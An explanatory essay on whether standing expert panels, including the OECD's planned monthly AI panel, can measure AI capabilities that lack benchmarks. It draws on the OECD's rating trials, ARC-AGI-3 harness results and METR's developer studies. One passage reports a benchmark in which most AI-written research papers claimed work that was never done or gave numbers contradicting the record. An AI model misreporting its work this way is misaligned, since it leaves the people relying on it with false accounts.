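# Standing expert panels as a way to measure AI capabilities that have no tests

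## What a standing expert panel is and what it would measure

A standing expert panel is a group of named experts who answer questions at regular intervals under fixed rules. The University of Chicago polls economists this way. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, plans to copy the format with a monthly panel of artificial intelligence (AI) experts, covering abilities that public tests miss. Supporters of such panels hope the experts' answers can measure what AI systems can do today in areas where nobody can measure it directly.

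A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as the tools it has, the time and money it may spend, and how often it must succeed. The definition includes the conditions because changing them can change the result substantially. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a test called ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, the model scored 99.9%, and the run cost less.

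A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A panel would measure unbenchmarked capabilities, which are those that have no accepted test or whose tests no longer show differences between systems.

### Why a capability may have no test

Some capabilities have no test because nobody has built one. The OECD set out to describe AI on nine scales, from language to social interaction, and wanted to base each on formal tests. It found decades of benchmarks for language and vision but no formal assessments for social interaction or creativity, so it used expert judgement to fill the gaps. Money and effort might close this kind of gap.

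They help less when a task has no agreed scoring. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), gives the example of robots in the physical world. Repeatable scoring is hard there because homes and workplaces are unpredictable, hardware differs, and many ways of doing a job are valid. Research is even harder to score. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate review committees. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. If reviewers cannot agree on which papers are good, it is hard to see what scoring rule would settle whether an AI system writes good ones.

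Benchmarks cluster where answers are easy to check, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distorts estimates of AI capability in both directions. A task precise enough to score is also precise enough to train for, which inflates results, while a capable system can fail a test because it hits a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes further and describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The direct evidence for this is still thin. It comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The study covered only two papers, and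 stronger models have come out since. But if the chasm is real, anyone who extends benchmark scores to untested work will overrate AI, and other sources of information on that work become more valuable.

The remaining reason is that systems become too good for the test to measure. ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast this can happen. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by acting. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's results table then shows 7.78% for an OpenAI model in July, 99.95% for its successor in early September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, eight months after the test came out.

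That series makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the July score came from the standard harness and the September score from one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's standard figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2. This is still very fast progress, but it leaves room for higher scores, so whether systems have outgrown a test can depend on the conditions under which they are tested.

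The same thing happened in mathematics. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, leading models scored under 2%, according to a 2025 call for proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's Tier 4. A score that high establishes only a minimum level of capability. To learn how far the capability extends beyond it, someone has to build a harder test or ask people who use the system.

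### How a panel differs from other ways of asking experts

A standing panel keeps its membership rules and at least some of its questions fixed so that later results can be compared with the first. A one-off survey may put the same questions to the same kind of people, but a single set of results can't show whether anything has changed.

In a forecasting panel, experts answer questions about the future. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, repeatedly surveys its experts about where AI is going. The great advantage of forecasts is that events eventually show whether they were right. If experts are asked what AI can do now because no test exists, there may never be a way to check their answers.

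Experts also grade AI outputs, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A grader judges a particular piece of work, while panellists usually have no common piece of work to look at and must draw on whatever they have seen, read or tried. Panellists therefore answer a broader question from looser evidence, and two of them may be thinking of quite different systems. Grading is the better method when it is practical, but Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers because each took days of a specialist's time.

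A panel keeps each expert's answer separate, so other people can see and count the disagreements. The members of a committee that writes a report, by contrast, argue towards a joint text and keep only the wording they can all sign.

### What would make a reading good

Suppose a nurse without a thermometer judges fever by feeling each child's forehead. The method is valid to the degree that it detects fever and not, say, which children have just come in from the sun. It is reliable if the nurse gives the same verdict on the same child two minutes later. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, a nurse whose hands are always cold will consistently find every forehead hot and be wrong about most of the children.

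Suppose a nurse knows that 30 of 100 children have a fever and says "30% likely" for every child. This nurse has perfect calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true, but the estimates are no use for deciding whom to treat. The nurse lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the statements that prove true than to those that prove false. A second nurse says 90% for each of the 30 children with a fever and 60% for each of the other 70. This nurse has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, since none of the children rated at 60% has a fever. A colleague who noticed the pattern could correct the second nurse's estimates, but no correction could make the first nurse's estimates show which children have a fever.

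An AI panel needs all four properties, and validity is the hardest to show. Open Philanthropy asks that high scores on any AI test go with high real-world performance in the relevant domain, and low scores with poor performance. It makes sense to ask the same of a panel's estimates, but checking them requires an independent measure of the capability, which is hard to find when the capability has no test.

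### The argument for panels

The case for using a panel as a measuring instrument rests on four premises:

1. Some important AI capabilities lack tests.
2. Experts know something about those capabilities.
3. A panel can extract that knowledge without large distortion.
4. Readings at different dates are comparable.

If all four hold, a panel can track over time what benchmarks miss. A single useful reading needs only the first three.

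Premise 1 looks safe, given everything above. Researchers could run large, realistic trials instead, but these are probably better seen as evidence for panellists to use than as a replacement for the panel. For example, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. Trials like this are informative, but each covers one task, often with one attempt, and somebody still has to judge what the result implies for app development in general.

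Premise 2 is plausible because experts use these systems, watch them fail and hear about unpublished results. But each expert knows the systems in a particular setup. In September 2026, a researcher who had seen GPT-6 Astra only through the standard harness could have formed a different view of it from a colleague who had used the adapted one. Experts can also be wrong about a subject they know deeply. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 expected that AI would continue to need more actions than people to learn a new game. ARC Prize found that Astra, on the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Judging present capabilities should be easier than forecasting them, but how much easier is an empirical question.

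The NeurIPS experiments are relevant to premise 3 because they found that decisions depended heavily on who reviewed a paper, even though the reviewers had the paper in front of them. A larger panel would average out much of that noise, but it would not remove errors that members share, for instance because they all read the same launch announcements or work for the same few companies.

Premise 4 fails if the panel's reading changes while AI stays the same, or stays the same while AI changes. The reading can change when members leave and others join. Experts who have grown used to good AI writing may also gradually raise their standard for "good", which would keep the reading flat while the systems improve.

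The first two premises are also in tension, and how much depends on why the test is missing. If nobody has built one, experts may already know from daily use how capable the systems are. If systems have outgrown the test, experts at least start from a known minimum level of ability. But if the task has no agreed scoring, experts face the same problem as test builders, because they may agree on everything the system does and still disagree on whether to call it success.

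### A hard case: negotiation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements of a capability evaluation. The statement "AI can negotiate as well as an experienced professional" lacks many of them, even though it sounds like something a panel could vote on.

A question put to the panel must name the system, including its version, and describe its operating context, such as its tools, its budget and whether it works by email or by voice. It must also define the task and the criterion of success. In negotiation, the task could be haggling over a used car or settling a labour dispute with six parties, and success could be measured by the price, the joint gain to both sides, or whether the deal still holds a year later. The baseline could be an average professional or a very good one, with or without AI help. The question must also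 specify who judges the outcome and whether the other side knows it is dealing with a machine.

These choices can change a panellist's answer. Suppose an AI system gets prices 3% better than a professional's on average, but accepts a ruinous clause in one deal out of fifty. A panellist thinking about average price would agree with the statement, while one thinking about whether to let the system sign contracts would disagree. A chart of the panel's answers would show them as divided about AI, even though they agree on the facts.

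A version that people could answer might read: "The best publicly available AI system, working by email from a client's written brief and without human help, gets terms at least as good as a purchasing manager with ten years' experience would get in at least half of comparable supply contracts under $1 million. It accepts a seriously harmful term no more often than the manager would." Panellists would also need to agree on what "seriously harmful" means, probably with examples.

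This version covers only a small part of negotiation, so a high reading is weak evidence of skill in labour disputes. It is also nearly specific enough to serve as the plan for a test, which someone with enough money could run by collecting the contracts, hiring the purchasing managers and making the comparison. Precise wording makes a panel's answers easier to interpret, but it also weakens the case for asking a panel.

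### What happens when a test arrives

Once a good test exists for a capability, there is little reason to keep asking experts to estimate the result. Such a test may be emerging for open-ended scientific research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, and the conditions that any acceptable follow-up must meet. Those conditions make grading more manageable even though no reference answer exists. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record. A panel's opinion on this kind of research in October 2026 would have added little to those figures.

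A panel therefore keeps losing the questions that have good evidence and is always left with those where evidence is thinnest. A capability can also return to the panel when systems outgrow its benchmark and no usable test remains. When a capability gains a test, the panel's organisers can compare the panel's earlier answers with the first scores, provided that the conditions match. This comparison may overstate how accurate the panel is on capabilities that still lack tests, because those that gain tests tend to be easier to define and score, and experts may well have judged them better.

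## The OECD's trials of expert ratings of current AI

Before planning a panel, the OECD tested whether computer scientists could rate current AI. Its trials between 2016 and 2022 are the most direct evidence on this question, because the experts mainly judged AI as it was at the time and the OECD published how much they disagreed.

The trials used questions from tests designed for people. Most came from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers reading and everyday mathematics among people aged 16 to 65. A literacy question might show a job advertisement or a web page and ask the reader to find something in it, while a numeracy question might involve a budget or a map. The experts judged whether AI could answer each question. Using an existing test avoids several of the problems in the negotiation example, since the task, the correct answer and the human baseline all come with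 the test.

### The 2016 pilot

In May 2016, 11 computer scientists spent two days rating whether AI could answer PIAAC questions, using Yes, No or Maybe. Nobody had built an AI system to take the test, so they had to imagine one. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), they assumed that a research team would have one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the questions, and could train a system on similar material.

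Without some rule of this kind, experts would have had to answer No to many questions merely because nobody had seen a reason to build the system. But the rule also made their answers depend on how much a team could get done in a year, as well as on what AI techniques could do. People who know the techniques well aren't necessarily good at estimating engineering projects.

By majority vote, the experts judged that AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions. The answer "Maybe" was ambiguous. As the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) explains, some experts chose it because they didn't know, while others meant a hesitant Yes. Using a test designed for humans also caused problems. The experts gave AI its lowest rating on a question about counting bottles in a picture, which most adults find easy. Computers can count easily, but the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable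 to computer vision. The low rating may well have been right, but it had little to do with numeracy.

### Agreement on reading, a split on numbers

The OECD repeated the exercise in December 2021, again with 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in 2016. They had two weeks to rate 113 questions online on a scale from 0% (a confident No) to 100% (a confident Yes). They then met online for four hours. The experts disagreed so much on the numeracy questions that in September 2022 the OECD asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI to rate those questions again.

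The majority of experts now thought AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions, up from 55%. The rise seemed plausible because large language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had arrived between the two ratings. Five of the six returning experts gave higher ratings than before, so new members don't explain the rise. The OECD concluded that AI read about as well as an adult at Level 3 on PIAAC's scale, which runs from below 1 to 5. About 90% of adults in the participating OECD countries are at or below Level 3.

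For numeracy, the majority of experts thought AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions. This rating was somewhat lower, and the experts agreed on it far less.

| 2021–22 ratings | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | About two-thirds |
| Lowest and highest average rating by one expert | 46% and 100% | Near 0% and near 100% |
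| Questions with a simple majority either way | 54 of 57 | 53 of 56 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority either way | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Answers of "Maybe" or "Don't know" | 20% | 12% |

A simple majority is a very weak standard with so few people, as the two rows on majorities show. In numeracy, about 13 of the 15 experts gave a definite answer to a typical question. If 13 people tossed coins, the larger side would contain 61% of them on average, and the larger side among the experts averaged 62%. The experts weren't guessing. Five of them rated AI at 20% or less across the numeracy test and four at 80% or more, so the verdict on a question often depended on one or two people in the middle. The OECD called the resulting conclusions arbitrary.

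The experts also gave fewer uncertain answers in numeracy than in literacy, so anyone relying on their stated confidence would have wrongly trusted the numeracy result more.

The ratings were even less reliable as a measure of change over time. AI's numeracy score came out 14 percentage points lower than in 2016, although the experts said in discussion that the capability had probably changed little. Counting only the six people who took part both times gives a steep rise. On Level 3 questions, their majority verdict went from 54% to 93%. One of the six, Vasile Rus, cut his average numeracy rating from 70% to 2%, explaining that he had imagined a much more general system the second time.

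### How one question divided the experts

Rus's explanation applies to most of the split, and one numeracy question shows how the split arose. The question includes a salesperson's logbook listing the miles travelled on each work trip, and the task is to work out her reimbursement for the last trip. This is the miles driven times a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. If she drove 200 miles at 40 cents a mile and the daily amount was $50, she would get $130.

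Some experts gave a high rating because they reasoned that a team could use current techniques to train an existing question-answering system on a large number of similar tables. Others accepted that this could work for the logbook but gave a low rating, because they took the task to be building one system for the whole numeracy test. That system would also have to read maps, graphs and pictures, and they doubted that anyone could combine all of these abilities.

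The two groups could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers. Their average rating would be near 50%, which would look like uncertainty about the logbook even though hardly anyone in the discussion was uncertain.

Taken literally, the OECD's instruction to imagine one system for each test supported the experts who gave low ratings, but what counts as one system is unclear. One of the optimists proposed training a separate system for each type of question, with a classifier in front to recognise the type and pass the question on. This would be a single system in the sense that it takes in questions and returns answers. The experts also thought that small changes to the questions could break it and that it would be useless outside PIAAC. Some of those who gave low ratings had in mind a system that learned from text and images together, and such systems were still at an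 early stage. The experts' ratings therefore depended on the design they had imagined.

The same problem existed in literacy, but it was milder because most literacy questions consist of plain text. Some experts thought a system could answer many questions by finding the passage whose wording was closest to the question. Others thought the system ought to understand the text, since it should also be able to answer similar questions outside the test. The experts split evenly on several questions with graphs.

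The OECD tried to fix the problem before it brought in the four specialists. It gave them nine example questions and a description of the skills that PIAAC tests, and asked them to describe a system before they rated it. It also replaced the $1 million budget with that of a major commercial AI project. The specialists said they understood what the system had to do, but one still gave mostly positive ratings, another gave very negative ones, and the other two were in between.

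This time the specialists disagreed about timing. Research on mathematical reasoning had moved quickly during 2022, and three of them argued that a year of engineering would now be enough to solve the test. The specialist with the lowest ratings judged the AI techniques available that day, but agreed that they would probably solve the test within a year. The development year was meant to make a question about current AI answerable, but because the field was moving so fast, it required the specialists to forecast progress.

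The experts agreed much more about AI in 2026 than about AI at the time. Most of the original 11 expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the specialists expected the same for numeracy. This is probably because they thought even the most demanding version of the system would be feasible by then, so it no longer mattered which version each expert had in mind. They are unlikely to have known more about AI five years ahead than about the AI of the day.

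### What the experts said and what they recorded

The 2021 trial used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate again. All 11 experts could change their answers in the survey after the meeting, but none did. In a chapter on the project's methods, Baret, Révai and colleagues report that experts often explained during the meeting how they would change their ratings, but didn't go back to the survey to do so. The OECD then dropped the option from later trials.

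The published percentages show what the experts thought before their meeting, where they heard about each other's evidence and found out that they had been imagining different systems.

Baret and colleagues also measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two experts each say Yes to 80% of the questions, picked at random. They will both say Yes to 64% of the questions and both say No to 4%, so they agree 68% of the time without knowing anything. Kappa is the agreement they achieve beyond that, as a share of the most they could achieve:

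kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two experts agree on 75% of the questions, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was generally low in the OECD's trials, which suggests that some of the high agreement on literacy came from most experts saying Yes most of the time. Such agreement supports a general claim that AI reads well, but it is weaker evidence of which questions AI would get wrong. Low kappa doesn't prove that the ratings are worthless, because kappa is hard to raise when nearly every question deserves the same answer.

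The experts agreed much more in conversation. They accepted that AI could answer most PIAAC literacy questions taken one at a time, given enough similar questions to train on, but that no system could yet handle the whole test as well as a strong human reader. Those two statements are probably more useful to a policymaker than the figure of 80%, which doesn't distinguish between answering separate questions and handling the whole test.

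Still, the ratings should not be dismissed as noise, because the discussions may have overstated how much the experts agreed. It is easier to agree that AI can answer "most" questions with "enough" training than to agree on question 20. People who disagree may also keep quiet in a meeting, which is one reason to collect anonymous ratings. Baret and colleagues concluded that, taking the discussions into account, overall agreement was possible in most cases, but they and the other organisers also had to decide what the group had agreed on.

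In 2022 the OECD asked experts to rate AI on practical tasks from tests that certify workers, in fields such as nursing and product design. It dropped the budget limit and let experts assume any amount of development work, as long as the techniques were already established. The ratings again varied considerably. Such tasks can require language, vision and robotics at once, and few people follow all three fields closely. Baret and colleagues suspected that experts underrate AI in areas they don't know because they haven't heard about the latest advances.

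### Trying to recruit a larger panel

A larger group of experts might do better if each expert knows only part of the field. The OECD tested this with 20 published science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Twelve experts who already worked with the project rated the questions first. The organisers then contacted 170 experienced computer scientists and 19 graduate students. Of these 189 people, 63 showed interest and 33 completed the survey.

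Fifteen of those 33 were students, so the larger panel is a weak test of whether more experts would help. Only 18 of the 170 experienced scientists finished.

The recruitment included a small experiment on incentives. The organisers randomly divided the 44 experienced scientists who had shown interest into four groups of 11. They offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both and the last nothing. More than half of the group offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of the group offered only co-authorship, and offering both worked best. In groups of 11, that means at least six people against at most two, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Baret and colleagues had no doubt that money mattered most. Participants most often gave interest in the assessment as their reason for taking part.

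Scientists who work in industry were particularly hard to recruit. Many were uncomfortable about taking part because they had to protect business secrets, and Baret and colleagues thought €800 might be too little to persuade them. Their absence would be a serious gap in a panel on current AI, since companies often know about results they haven't published. A panel without their staff can easily end up measuring the published state of the art, with a delay.

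The larger group gave somewhat lower ratings than the original experts. Its average confidence that AI would succeed was 73% on easy questions, 53% on medium ones and 45% on hard ones, compared with 78%, 62% and 56% in the original group. The OECD considered these results similar, concluded that more experts add no value, and decided to keep working with small groups it already knew.

That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but the evidence for it is weak. The two groups differed most on the hardest questions, where a panel's opinion would be most useful. The project's existing experts had also recommended 119 of the 170 scientists contacted, and 13 of the 18 who finished, so agreement between the groups could come from shared sources.

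### A check against GPT-3.5

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. Experts had rated current AI on 16 of the science questions the year before. The OECD compared their ratings directly with the results for GPT-3.5, because that model already existed when the experts gave their ratings.

GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16 questions. The experts' average rating was high for 11 of those and 47% for the other. Of the four questions it got wrong, the experts had rated two as unlikely to be solved and two as likely, at 55% and 62%. The OECD took this as evidence that experts can correctly assess current AI despite being uncertain about many things.

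If an average above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said Yes to every question would have been right about 12. The experts deserve some credit for picking out two of the four failures and for being fairly close to 50% on the three questions they got wrong. But with 16 questions, an advantage of one correct answer could easily be luck.

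The comparison is also imperfect because the experts had rated an imaginary system that a team would design for the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had adapted to PISA. A specially prepared system might have solved the two questions on which the experts seemed too optimistic. The check is therefore reasonably good for detecting when experts underrate AI, as it did in one case, but poor for detecting when they overrate it, because a failure by GPT-3.5 doesn't prove that every system the experts could have had in mind would fail. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the questions in training, since they came from material published after the 2006 and 2015 rounds of PISA.

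Still, the trial compared expert ratings of current AI, question by question, with the measured performance of a system from the same period, which is rare in this field. A trial with several hundred questions, in which experts rated a named model, would be much more informative.

### Why the OECD turned to direct tests

By 2023 the OECD had decided against making expert ratings its main source. It wanted to update its measures every two to five years, and Baret and colleagues doubted that it could do this with a large group of experts. Even small groups had taken more time and money than they expected, and the experts' numerical ratings still didn't agree well enough after several rounds of better instructions.

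The OECD had also noticed that experts kept citing benchmark results to explain their ratings. If the experts were mostly passing on benchmark scores, it made sense for the OECD to collect the scores itself. It kept expert judgement for selecting and interpreting tests, and for areas that had no tests.

This division of labour is reasonable, but the trials gave little assurance about expert ratings in areas without tests, where the OECD now needed them. The ratings were best where benchmarks already existed. The experts found literacy easier to rate because the questions resembled existing AI products and benchmarks, such as SQuAD, a large set of reading-comprehension questions. Numeracy was harder because fewer researchers had worked on anything like it.

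This is less of a problem for some untested tasks than for others. The OECD points out that researchers ignore some tasks because AI still clearly cannot do them, and experts should easily recognise those cases. The difficult cases are tasks that AI is just beginning to manage, with little published evidence either way. Policymakers would most like early warning about these tasks, and numeracy in 2021 was probably one of them.

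### The indicators and their age

The OECD released the result of its new approach, the AI Capability Indicators, on 3 June 2025. Of the nine indicators, three concern seeing and acting in the physical world (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence) and two concern dealing with people (language and social interaction). The other four are creativity, problem solving, critical thinking (including metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking), and memory, which the OECD groups with learning and knowledge. The team also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the release.

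Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as retrieving information as Google Search does, and Level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The middle levels often have benchmarks, but many of the higher ones don't, so the OECD had experts estimate AI's performance at those levels. A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them.

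These scales avoid some of the problems with PIAAC because experts rate performance that AI has already shown, and no longer have to imagine what a team could build in a year. But they are much coarser. AI scored between Level 2 and Level 3 across the nine scales, and the levels are so far apart that a system could improve a great deal without changing level. Words such as "robust" and "reliable" could also cause the kind of disagreement that divided the numeracy experts.

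The ratings are also old. The OECD fixed them in November 2024, seven months before publishing them. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a summary from a digital-policy project, gives the example of GPT-4o, which received Level 3 for language and missed a higher level partly because it hallucinated. Models have changed a great deal since then, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows.

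The age of the ratings matters because other work builds on them. In May 2026 the OECD published a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI. It compares the capabilities an occupation requires with those of current AI on the nine indicators, and combines the differences into a "capability gap". A small gap means that AI is close to meeting the job's requirements. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 2.0 for production jobs and 2.6 for sales, compared with 5.8 for legal jobs and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD presents these figures as measures of potential exposure, not as a forecast of job losses.

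The exposure measure therefore relies entirely on the indicators. If experts rated AI's social interaction one level too low, the error would carry over to every occupation that depends on social interaction. The OECD had planned a first update of the ratings for early 2026, so the measure may use newer ones, but its summary refers only to "current AI systems" and gives no date. If it uses the ratings from November 2024, they were 18 months old when the measure was published.

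### The planned monthly panel

A monthly panel could help keep such ratings current. In June 2025 the OECD announced that it would recruit experts that year and start surveying them in 2026, following the Chicago model. The experts would respond to key statements about what AI can do, and the OECD hoped they would notice early when researchers began to make progress on problems that had been too hard.

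A standing panel would solve some of the trials' problems. Responding to a few statements a month is far less work than rating 113 test questions, so experts should be easier to recruit and may be more willing to stay. Today's leading models also handle text, images and charts together, so organisers can now ask about a named model instead of an imaginary one.

But a one-sentence statement gives experts less information than a PIAAC question does, and even with PIAAC questions they imagined different systems. The Chicago format also has no meeting where they could discover this. The trials suggest two simple precautions. Organisers could have a few experts discuss a draft statement before the whole panel answers it, so that any misunderstandings can be fixed in the wording. They could also ask separately about an existing model as it is, a version adapted to the task, and what a team could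 build within a year. If the logbook question had been split this way, the experts might have largely agreed on each of the three answers, instead of appearing to disagree about AI.

There is no public sign that the panel has started. In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* named two priorities for the year: keeping the indicators up to date with public evidence, and linking them to job tasks and skills. It did not mention an expert panel. In June 2026, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the new exposure measure prominently but did not mention a panel either. The OECD may have postponed the panel, dropped it, or begun recruiting without an announcement.

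## Expert beliefs about AI compared with later measurements

The case for a panel assumes that experts know something about what AI can do. The OECD could check this on only 16 PISA questions, where its experts barely did better than always answering Yes. Other researchers have since recorded what people believed about AI and then measured whether they were right. Only a few such cases exist, and several involve forecasts, but they show more about how experts go wrong than the PISA questions do.

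### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers maintained large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

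METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. These outside experts got a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

In METR's study, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and the outside experts expected a cut of about 38% or 39%. After the study, the developers believed that AI had cut task time by 20%, but the measurements showed a 19% increase. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' later estimate is far outside that range.

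The developers' estimate after the study matters most for a panel, because they were describing their own recent work. But a developer does each task only once, either with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. They could easily have mistaken less effort for less time, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether ease explained the result.

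The mistaken belief probably caused part of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had known when it was slowing them down.

However, the slowdown shrank steadily as their predicted time saving grew, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least a third. They could partly tell which tasks suited AI better, but they were wrong about whether it helped on average. A panel's ranking of capabilities may therefore deserve more trust than its statement that AI can or cannot do something. Organisers could correct the panel's overall estimate only if they had a measurement to compare it with.

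The trial only covered developers working on code they knew extremely well. The choice of tasks may also have mattered. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. Leaving out such tasks could explain why developers' general impression of AI was better than the trial's result. But it can't explain why they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, because METR asked them to estimate this for the tasks they had completed in the study.

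### What METR's follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded in its February 2026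 progress report that newer models do speed developers up.

So the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to current AI. An expert who read the first trial and kept telling a panel that AI slows experienced developers would probably have been wrong within a year. The follow-up doesn't make the developers' beliefs about the first trial any more accurate, but it adds some further evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up more. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving, compared with 6% across all tasks.

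Better AI had made the experiment harder to run, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI dropped out. METR has continued to ask people for their own estimates. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR thought this might be because they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, telling panellists about past errors could change their answers, though nobody knows whether the staff's lower estimates were more accurate.

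### A virology test that AI passed years early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people chosen for their past forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform the best of the five teams of virologists that had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments.

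*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a July 2025 TIME report, so the median respondent expected to wait more than five years for a result that came within about four months.

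The experts were answering a question about the future, but to be so wrong, they probably also misjudged the present. Anyone who knew that AI was close to the top team's score would probably not have expected closing the remaining gap to take until the 2030s, unless they thought progress was about to stall. However, o3 may have been a large jump over the models available at the time of the survey. Asking the experts how the best model at that time would score would have shown how much of their error concerned the present.

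The respondents could not have looked up the answer, because a researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was testing AI systems on the virology questions during the survey and published the results only in April. The institute had also chosen its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity. A panel on AI in medicine or law would face a similar choice between people who know the field and people who know AI systems, and would probably need both.

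Doing well on the virology test is also a different capability from helping someone in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, a trial tested how well several then-current models, including o3, could help people with laboratory work.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received goals but no protocols. A random half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

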